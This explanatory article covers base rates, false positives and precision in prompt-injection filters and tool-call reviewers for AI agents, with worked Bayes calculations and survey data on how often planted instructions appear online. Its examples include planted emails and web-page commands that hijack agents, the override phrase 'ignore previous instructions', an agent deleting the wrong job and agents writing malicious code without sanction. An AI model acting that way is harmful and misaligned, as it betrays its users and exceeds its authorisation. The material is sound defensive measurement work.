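# Base rates and false positives in language-model security filters

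## What do these filters check, and how are their errors counted?

A security filter for an AI agent is software, usually a small classifier or a second language model, that screens what the agent reads or is about to do and flags anything that looks like an attack or a dangerous action. It can flag something harmless (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). Developers can measure how often each error happens, but a filter's usefulness also depends on how often real attacks appear among the emails, web pages and commands an agent handles on an ordinary day, and they appear rarely.

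An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task. A person states the task in plain language, and the model picks a tool, such as an email search, a web browser or a command line. It then issues a tool call, which names the tool and supplies the data to send to it. The tool returns a tool output, which might be a list of messages or the text of a page. The program around the model adds that output to the context (the text the model works from). The model then decides on the next step, and even a modest task can take many rounds.

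### Planted instructions and overeager actions

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's automated attack-finding system produced. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the planted text as a genuine instruction, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

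*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to how developers build agents. They combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input to the model, without clearly separating them. CAISI calls the attack agent hijacking and classes it as indirect prompt injection, a term that distinguishes it from attacks a user types into the chat.

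Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This is an overeager action, an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. There is no planted text for a filter to find, so only a check on the action itself can stop it.

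### Where a filter can sit

An input filter screens text, such as a tool output, before the agent reads it. In the resignation case, it would check the email for instructions aimed at the agent. A tool-call reviewer approves or denies an action the agent proposes, before the action runs. It would examine the call that sends the letter and judge whether a user who wanted an out-of-office reply had authorised a resignation. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex both have tool-call reviewers. According to its documentation, Microsoft's Foundry platform offers filters at both of these points, as well as on the user's prompt and the agent's final answer. The last two date from when filters guarded chatbots.

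A filter's position limits what it can catch. Microsoft notes in presenting its Agent Control Specification, a set of rules for policing agents, that classifiers often receive text without knowing which tool is about to run or what the agent has already handled. An input filter in that situation must judge the text almost entirely by its wording. A tool-call reviewer can consider the user's request, but it acts only after the agent has gone astray, and it can't block harm that involves no tool call, such as when a planted instruction only changes how the agent answers by making it reply in a scrambled encoding.

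Developers therefore stack filters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source filters from Meta. In one example, a travel-planning agent opens a review page with a hidden command to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. An input filter called PromptGuard scans the page first. If it misses the command, a second model checks the agent's reasoning, as it is produced, for a shift away from planning a trip. Either filter can stop the attack before the agent makes the web request that would send the data out.

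### What can follow a flag

When a filter flags text, the developer decides what happens next, and the mildest choice is to log the flag. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter for planted instructions and hostile user prompts, returns separate values for "detected" and "filtered", so a developer can record a detection and still let the text through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using a similar mode to count a filter's mistakes before letting it block any customer's work.

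The next step up is to warn the agent. Anthropic's input filter adds a note telling the agent to treat the suspect content with caution and keep to what the user asked for, but the agent still gets the content. In the travel example, PromptGuard instead drops the flagged page before it enters the context. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar approach for the Gemini assistant, which leaves out any emails or files that contain malicious instructions and answers the question from the rest, or gives no answer if none are left.

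A tool-call reviewer can deny the action and return the reason, so the agent can look for a safer route. The software can also stop the whole task, as LlamaFirewall does when its second model detects a hijack, or ask a person for approval. Some products ask for approval based on the type of action alone, even when nothing has been flagged. For example, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* suggests pausing for approval before cancellations, edits and shell commands.

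The effect of a wrong flag depends on how the software responds to it. Anthropic reports that its agent usually needs one retry after an action is wrongly denied. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which compares fifteen input filters, assumes that the software either drops the flagged output or halts for a human, and counts the user's task as lost in both cases. That assumption is fair for Liu's tests, where every tool output came from a step in the reference solution. But an agent that browses twenty pages and loses an irrelevant one might still finish its task.

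### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every item a filter screens is either an attack or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. (For a tool-call reviewer, read "dangerous action" for "attack".) Suppose a filter screens 1,000 items, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
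| Harmless items | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The text that triggers a false positive can look very innocent. In one of Liu's tests, a user asked for a password change and a banking tool returned the message "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly available input filter, gave that message an attack score of 1.00.

All the usual measures come from these counts:

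| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the filter flags | 18 / 900 | 2% |
| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) | share of attacks that the filter flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | share of attacks that the filter lets through | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are attacks | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
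| Precision | share of flags that are right | 90 / 108 | 83% |
| Likelihood ratio | detection rate divided by false-positive rate | 90% / 2% | 45 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 972 / 1,000 | 97.2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In this example, the filter flags 2 percent of harmless items, yet 18 of its 108 flags, or 17 percent, are wrong. The false-positive, detection and miss rates each use a single row of the first table, so they stay the same if the filter receives the same kinds of item in a different mix. Precision uses both rows and falls as attacks become rarer, by an amount that Bayes' theorem gives. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live system.

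### The threshold

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the filter flags any item that scores above a set threshold. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, takes no action, and lets the developer choose the threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces both false positives and correct detections. In the example above, a higher threshold might flag 9 harmless items instead of 18 and catch 70 attacks instead of 90. The filter's operating point would then have moved from a 2 percent false-positive rate with 90 percent detection to a 1 percent false-positive rate with 70 percent detection.

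Real filters can have a much worse tradeoff between catching attacks and raising false alarms. Liu ran PIGuard on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that researchers use to test agents. He ran each task's correct tool calls once in a clean environment and again with attacks inserted, and labelled an output as injected if it differed between the two runs. This produced 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs but also flagged 20 percent of the harmless ones. When the threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1 percent of the injected ones.

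A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it, so researchers often report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 1 percent. Another common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarises a filter's performance over all possible thresholds, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Filters with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a given false-positive rate. On Meta's private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.987 for the first PromptGuard and 0.98 for the larger version of its successor. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the first caught 21.2 percent of attacks and the successor caught 97.5 percent.

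### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the most familiar measure, but it is misleading when attacks are rare. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate, yet it detects no attacks. The filter from the table, with 90 percent detection and 2 percent false positives, would have a lower expected accuracy of about 98 percent, even though it catches most attacks. Google's teaching material on machine learning gives a similar example, in which a class appears 1 percent of the time and a model that always answers "negative" is 99 percent accurate.

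Security researchers have complained for years about misleading performance measures. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists two separate mistakes. The first is choosing a measure that ignores imbalanced data or the need for few false positives. The second, the base-rate fallacy, is overestimating a system by interpreting a measure without considering how heavily harmless items outnumber attacks.

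The F1 score, which many papers on filters report, avoids part of the trouble with accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate (0.87 in the example), so a filter that never flags anything scores zero. But it still depends on the mix of items in the test set, and it can be high even if the filter wrongly flags much of one kind of harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a filter with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data that flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They had picked those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the result does not estimate how often the filter would flag harmless prompts in everyday traffic.

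### One percent of what?

These rates are calculated over different units. A filter may score chunks of text, whole tool outputs or tool calls, while the people who run it care about sessions and users. Prompt Guard takes long inputs in segments of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Liu scored each input by its worst segment. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of ten segments has a 9.6 percent chance of being flagged, and a session with a hundred harmless segments has a 63 percent chance.

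Errors in practice are not independent, so a formula alone cannot convert an error rate from one unit to another, such as from outputs to tasks. Liu measured both rates on 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the outputs and at least one output in 59.8 percent of the tasks. A ProtectAI filter flagged almost the same share of outputs, 30.1 percent, but at least one output in 69.1 percent of the tasks.

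What counts as one item can be a matter of convention. When an agent strings several commands together in one line, Anthropic's reviewer treats the whole line as a single action. A reviewer that judged each command separately would have more items to screen and different error rates, even if the agent did the same things.

The unit of counting matters just as much for attacks. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent running a Claude model from October 2024 and found an average success rate of 57 percent for one attempt. When it made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80 percent. These figures measure how often attacks on the agent succeeded, not how often a filter missed them, but a filter's miss rate per attempt needs the same care if an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts at a task would almost certainly include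 a success, so some tasks evidently resisted repeated attempts much better than others.

The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. If 1,000 sessions have 200 tool outputs each, and only one of those outputs contains a planted email, the base rate is one in 1,000 per session but one in 200,000 per tool output. Combining the per-session base rate with a per-output false-positive rate will greatly overstate the filter's precision.

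## If attacks are rare, what share of a filter's flags is real?

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if the filter seldom misjudges an item. Harmless items so outnumber attacks that mistakenly flagging a small percentage of them can produce more false flags than there are attacks. Researchers studying computer break-ins worked this out in the 1990s, and the same calculation applies to filters for AI agents.

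### A day with a million tool outputs

Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000,000 tool outputs a day, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. The company's input filter has a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since measuring the real base rate is a problem of its own. On an average day the filter would produce these results:

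| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with planted instructions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, so precision is just under 1 percent. Someone reviewing flagged outputs at random would read about a hundred for every real attack, even though the filter classified 99 percent of everything it screened correctly.

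The same steps work for any filter. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* items, *bN* are attacks, and the filter correctly flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* items are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

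This is Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing a conditional probability. The detection rate is the probability that the filter flags an item, given that the item is an attack. Precision is the reverse, the probability that a flagged item is an attack. In the example, the detection rate is 99 percent and precision is 1 percent, even though the two definitions sound alike.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of attacks with the number of harmless items. Among flagged items, the ratio of attacks to harmless items is *bd* to (1 − *b*)*f*, which splits into two factors:

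odds after a flag = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

The first factor is the prior odds, the odds of an attack before the filter gives a verdict. The second is the likelihood ratio. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the odds after a flag are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. This means one in every 102 flags is a real attack, which matches the table.

For half the flags to be real, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be 9,999. If the detection rate stays at 99 percent, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000. This is also the base rate, and that is no coincidence: when attacks are rare and a filter catches nearly all of them, half its flags are real at the point where its false-positive rate equals the base rate. Here is the example again with lower false-positive rates and the same 99 attacks caught:

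| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic statement of the problem. An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued that false alarms were the real limit on these systems, at a time when researchers were concentrating on catching more intrusions.

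Axelsson opened with a medical test that has the same numbers as the example above. The test gives the right result for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. He remarked that this result often surprises people, himself included, because intuition tends to leave out the base rate.

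He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

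Putting this base rate into Bayes' theorem gave Axelsson the following results:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | about two thirds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | about 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

The 1999 text gives the two-thirds result as "0.66%", a misprint for 66 percent. Axelsson corrected it in the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

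The 2 percent figure can be checked by counting. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, with each intrusion confined to one event. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and 2 out of 102 is about 2 percent. Axelsson thought that with a hundred false alarms a day, nobody would care when the alarm went off.

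Axelsson compared the false-positive rate he required with the results of three published evaluations of intrusion detectors. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would have been real. The best came close to the required rate, including one that matched activity against patterns of known attacks in a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson doubted that this detector would do as well on live networks. The testers had varied the attacks between the training data and the final test, but he suspected that they had left the harmless background traffic much the same, which would make false alarms look rarer than in real use. He concluded that nobody had yet shown whether detectors could meet the required rate.

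### Why better detection barely raises precision

In Axelsson's scenario, raising the detection rate from 70 to 100 percent only raises precision from 58 to 67 percent. The detection rate can't go above 100 percent, so improving detection in a filter that already catches 70 percent of attacks can multiply the odds that a flag is real by at most 1.43. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth multiplies those odds by ten, and a developer can in principle do so again.

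Better detection still matters. If the filter in the million-output example caught 90 percent of attacks instead of 99, it would miss ten attacks a day instead of one, but its precision would fall only from 0.98 to 0.89 percent. Anyone who compared the two filters by precision alone would therefore find them almost equal.

A "no flag" verdict has the reverse problem, because it is nearly always right even when the filter is poor. In the example, 989,901 of the 989,902 outputs that the filter lets through are harmless, or 99.9999 percent. A program that flagged 1 percent of outputs at random would, on average, catch one attack and let through 99, but 99.99 percent of the outputs it let through would still be harmless, because 99.99 percent of all outputs are. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse".

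It is informative when a good filter doesn't flag an output, but a percentage so close to 100 makes that hard to see. The chance that an output contains an attack drops from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000 once the real filter lets it through, but stays at 1 in 10,000 if the random program does.

### The same effect in prompt-injection filters

Shire and Kim applied the calculation to two filters for their 2026 benchmark. They had trained both from existing language models, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, to tell injections from harmless prompts. Attacks made up slightly more than half of their ordinary test set. They then worked out what precision the same filters would have if attacks were rarer:

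| Harmless prompts per attack | DeBERTa-v3 filter | DistilBERT filter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (a 90:10 mix) | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The reader can reproduce the DeBERTa-v3 column from rates that Shire and Kim report for one of their test sets. On that set, the filter caught about 99 percent of attacks and flagged 1.3 percent of harmless prompts. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are attacks, the filter catches 99 of them and wrongly flags about 1,299 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Precision is then 99 out of 1,398, or 7.1 percent, which differs from the published 7.0 percent only because the rates are rounded.

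All three figures in that column also imply the same likelihood ratio, about 75, while those for the DistilBERT filter imply about 39. The likelihood ratio can be used to calculate precision at base rates that aren't in the table. The DeBERTa-v3 filter's precision is roughly 99 percent on the original test set, which contains many attacks, but it would be about 0.7 percent if one item in 10,000 were an attack.

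These figures are calculated from test results and assume that the two error rates would stay the same in live traffic. The test prompts were single messages in English, not outputs from an agent's tools. Both filters did much worse on harmless prompts about security, so precision would be even lower for an agent that handled many of them.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argued that because attacks are rare, a usable filter needs an extremely low false-positive rate, and it compared filters at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the filter trained for the paper caught 65.3 percent of the attacks in the test set, and Meta's first PromptGuard caught 9.4 percent.

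Those results give likelihood ratios of 653 and 94. On the day with a million tool outputs, the PromptShield filter would catch about 65 attacks and raise 1,000 false flags, for a precision of about 6 percent. PromptGuard would raise as many false flags but catch only nine attacks, for a precision of about 0.9 percent. The imagined filter at the start of this section has almost the same precision as PromptGuard but catches 99 attacks, so precision alone doesn't measure how much protection a filter offers.

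Where a developer places a filter also affects the base rate. Jacob and colleagues distinguish between an application that screens its own requests and a model provider that screens everything its customers send. The provider's traffic includes ordinary chatbot conversations, which almost never contain an injection because users have little reason to attack themselves. Including those conversations lowers the base rate, so the same filter has lower precision.

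Precision rises when attacks make up a larger share of what the filter checks. Suppose the company in the example could identify the 90 percent of its harmless tool outputs that come from sources no outsider can write to, and let them skip the filter. If the false-positive rate on the rest stayed at 1 percent, false flags would fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, and precision would rise to 9 percent. Cutting the filter's false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would achieve the same improvement, provided that the company is right about which sources are safe.

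A ROC curve, a common way to present a filter's performance, can hide the effect of rare attacks. It plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, but doesn't show the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* illustrates this with artificial data containing one attack for every hundred harmless items. The ROC curve looks excellent, but a plot of precision against detection rate for the same scores shows that the classifier would be impractical for many security uses.

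### Erbacher's recount

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, asked how many people it would take to read the alarms, whereas Axelsson had asked what share of them would be real. Erbacher started from a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a figure from 2011. At about 871 bytes per packet (the small unit in which networks send data), that is nearly 120 million packets an hour.

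Erbacher assumed that 0.37 percent of packets would cause a false alarm, a rate he considered typical of detectors that don't rely on known attack patterns, and perhaps optimistic. That would produce about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift for a single detection tool. For comparison, he cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37 percent of responding executives reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

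Erbacher says that only the order of magnitude of the number of analysts matters. Even that depends on counting every flagged packet as a separate alarm. Software that merged repeated alarms from one connection would produce far fewer. He recommends research into such merging, and into removing packets known to be harmless before they reach the detector. He also assumes that a person reads every alarm. A filter that drops flagged tool outputs automatically needs no analysts, but its false positives remove harmless outputs that the agent may need for its task.

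Erbacher also found that researchers use the same terms for different quantities. Some of the papers he lists define "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless items that a detector flags, but at least one defines it as the share of flags that are wrong. For the filter in the million-output example, the first definition gives 1 percent and the second gives 99 percent. Similarly, one paper uses "detection rate" for what others call precision. Axelsson uses the first, more usual definition of false alarm rate, but switches to the second when he discusses how many alarms an officer would tolerate and describes a "50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms. Readers who compare published rates therefore need to check which denominator each paper uses.

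### What the calculation assumes

The numbers used in Bayes' theorem may not stay fixed. A single base rate is an average, and attacks can come in bursts. If all 100 attacks in the example arrived within one hour, and the million outputs were spread evenly over the day, precision would be about 19 percent during that hour, and every flag in the other 23 hours would be false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that changes in attackers' behaviour can change the ratio of attacks to harmless items over time. Base rates can also differ between sources, so a flag on an email from a stranger may deserve more attention than a flag on a calendar entry the user wrote.

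The calculation also assumes that a filter's error rates stay the same between a test set and a live system, but the live system usually has different harmless text as well as fewer attacks. Liu found that one version of ProtectAI's filter flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages and 66.9 percent of tool outputs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. A company that screened a million such outputs a day and expected the web-page rate would plan for 5,000 false flags and get about 669,000.

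Even on the right kind of text, very low false-positive rates are hard to confirm. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs that Liu collected. But a filter with a true false-positive rate of 0.2 percent would also have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none, if its errors were independent. At that rate, with 100 attacks in a million outputs, fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be real even if it caught every attack. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent harmless outputs without any flags. Outputs from the same few tools resemble one another, so a test that uses them would need more.

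The detection rate isn't fixed either, because attackers can rewrite their text until a filter misses it. Such rewriting lowers precision slightly but greatly weakens security.

Precision also treats all flags alike. Axelsson's model has only one kind of intrusion, though he acknowledged that some kinds are easier to detect than others. A classifier's score can separate strong flags from weak ones, so a reviewer who starts with the highest scores may find real attacks sooner than the average precision suggests. This only helps if harmless items tend to score lower than attacks, and PIGuard's score of 1.00 for "Password updated." shows that they don't always. Erbacher writes that researchers similarly hope analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but he objects that nobody has tested this.

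### What a flag is worth at 1 percent precision

A filter with low precision can still be useful. Across all outputs, one in 10,000 contains an attack; among flagged outputs, one in 102 does. The filter catches 99 of the day's 100 attacks by flagging about 1 percent of the traffic. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm false flags and missed attacks cause.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure from intrusion detection that takes the base rate into account, the "intrusion detection capability" proposed by Gu and colleagues. A detector's verdict removes some of the initial uncertainty, in the information-theoretic sense, about whether an item is an attack, and the score is the fraction removed. A useless detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The filter in the million-output example scores about 0.44, despite its 1 percent precision. With a false-positive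 rate of 1 in 10,000, it would score about 0.85.

A low-precision filter that takes little compute can also select which outputs get a check that takes more. Suppose a second filter, with the same error rates, examines only the 10,098 flagged outputs. If its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would flag about 98 of the 99 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless outputs. Precision would rise from 1 percent to just under 50 percent, but about one more attack a day would be missed. However, two filters trained on similar examples are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and if the second flagged everything the first did, precision would stay at 1 percent.

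## How rare are attacks on AI agents, and can the rate be measured?

As of October 2026, no AI provider appears to have published how often planted instructions turn up in the material its agents read. The public figures come from researchers' scans of web pages and agent add-ons, and range from about one item in 124,000 to one in five. Both the 1 in 10,000 assumed in the million-output example and Axelsson's 2 in 100,000 fall within that range, but it is too wide to support either.

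### Planted text, working attacks and dangerous actions

The attack rate for an agent can mean the share of the text it reads that contains planted instructions, the share that contains planted instructions the agent would follow, or the share of its proposed actions that are dangerous for any reason. These rates can differ enormously.

An input filter's precision depends on how common planted text is, because flagging an attack that would have failed still counts as a correct flag. The danger to the user depends on how much of that text would succeed, which varies with the model, its tools and the format in which it receives a page. For a tool-call reviewer, the base rate is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, including overeager ones.

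These rates can change separately. If a developer trains a model to ignore planted instructions, fewer of them work, but the number on the web stays the same. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog tracks prompt injection, quotes a count of dangerous actions from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. In the most serious case, the agent itself wrote malicious code and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept it. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access, so the count can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary office work.

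### Web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count of planted text. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 20,350 pages that matched at least one of 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They grouped similar matches and inspected them to remove tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection, which left 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

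The phrase search wrongly flagged only about 9 pages per million, but real injections were about as rare, at 8 pages per million, so just over half of its flags were false. A classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have flagged 12 million harmless pages, far too many to check by hand.

Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because their narrow search could not detect instructions that were disguised, written in most languages other than English, placed inside images, or shown only to AI agents. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login.

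Many of the instructions they found are not what a company would call an attack. Their full collection of 15,387 injections, which includes some from two search engines for internet-connected machines, contains 4,093 that try to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, 3,096 that try to expose bots, and 8,894 that try to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage. One injection can have several purposes. Only 13 ask for confidential data, and 157 try to make the system run commands. These two kinds appear on at most 151 pages, so even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the rate would be one page in 8 million. A company that counts only these two kinds would therefore get a base rate at least sixty times lower than one that counts every planted instruction.

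Some of this text never reaches an agent. Of the 12,075 injections from Common Crawl, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends along with a page. Software that passes only the page's text to the model discards these headers.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of trials when they received plain text and in 1.1 percent when they received the page's HTML code. Small models followed it most often, in 8 percent of plain-text trials. Applying the 3.9 percent rate to the page count gives about one working injection in 3 million pages. This estimate is rough because the sample weighted rare and common injections equally, and a model that summarises a page has no tools to misuse.

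In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Its staff searched for phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless text about prompt injection, and most of the malicious ones looked like experiments or pranks. Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't say how many pages it contained.

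Agents also don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted text among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates among sites ranked below the top 100,000. Job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even in some of the more popular groups. An agent that screens job adverts will probably encounter more planted text than one that reads the news.

### Email and agent extensions

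Email providers are well placed to measure the rate in inboxes, but they have published little data. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to make an AI assistant remember a company as, for example, a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, often through a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft counted distinct prompts instead of messages and did not say how many emails it had examined, so its results don't give a rate.

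Researchers have better numbers for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent new abilities. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Pattern matching, with help from a language model, flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the skills collected. Two other scanners had flagged 26.1 and 10.7 percent of skills, but neither scan had established malicious intent.

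The rate varies greatly between registries. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on auditing skills, cites the networking company Cisco for the figures on a third registry, ClawHub:

| Registry | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest | 25,187 | 21 | 0.08% |
| skillsmp.com | 73,193 | 136 | 0.19% |
| ClawHub | about 4,000 (implied) | over 800 | about 20% |

Part of the gap may come from differences in method. *Technical Report* (2026) states that reviewers confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand in a scan of ClawHub and had no time to review everything their software had flagged. The skill figures also measure something slightly different from the web figures, because a malicious skill may steal passwords with an ordinary script and contain no instructions aimed at the agent.

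Planted text seems rarer in descriptions of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 18 servers with suspicious descriptions among 31,058 entries in four registries, about 0.06 percent. Five of the 18 descriptions seemed to be the result of carelessness rather than hostile intent. The denominator is also uncertain because the paper calls the entries tools in one place and treats them as servers in another.

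### Benchmarks and contests

Benchmarks can't provide any of these rates, because their designers choose how many attacks to include. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, so attacks are about 300 times as common as in the two registries that Liu and colleagues searched. The designers had good reason to include so many, because a detection rate measured on a handful of attacks is unreliable. At the registries' rate of 0.16 percent, they would have needed about 2.5 million skills to find 3,944 malicious ones.

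The share of attacks is even higher in contests. Willison describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it, and all failed. Nearly every email in that inbox was an attack because the owner had invited them. The result is evidence of how well the assistant resisted those attempts, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary inbox receives such emails.

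### Working back from the flags

A developer with a live filter knows what share of items it flags and might hope to calculate the number of attacks from that. Call the flagged share *s*, which is the denominator of the precision formula:

*s* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The base rate equals the share flagged minus the false-positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

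Suppose a filter flags 1.05 percent of tool outputs and detects 90 percent of attacks. The estimate then depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Calculation (in percent) | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.15 / 89.1 | 0.17% |
| 1.0% | 0.05 / 89.0 | 0.06% |
| 1.1% | −0.05 / 88.9 | −0.06% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can triple the estimated attack rate or give an impossible negative value. The detection rate matters much less. With a false-positive rate of 1.0 percent, lowering the assumed detection rate from 90 to 70 percent raises the estimate only from 0.056 to 0.072 percent.

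To measure a false-positive rate of about 1 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 38,000 independent harmless outputs. Measuring it to within a hundredth of a point takes 3.8 million, and even that is too coarse if the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, because the margin of error is as large as the base rate. The outputs should come from the live system, and someone has to confirm that they are harmless. If the developer assumes that all live traffic is harmless, the measured false-positive rate equals the flagged share and the formula gives a base rate of zero.

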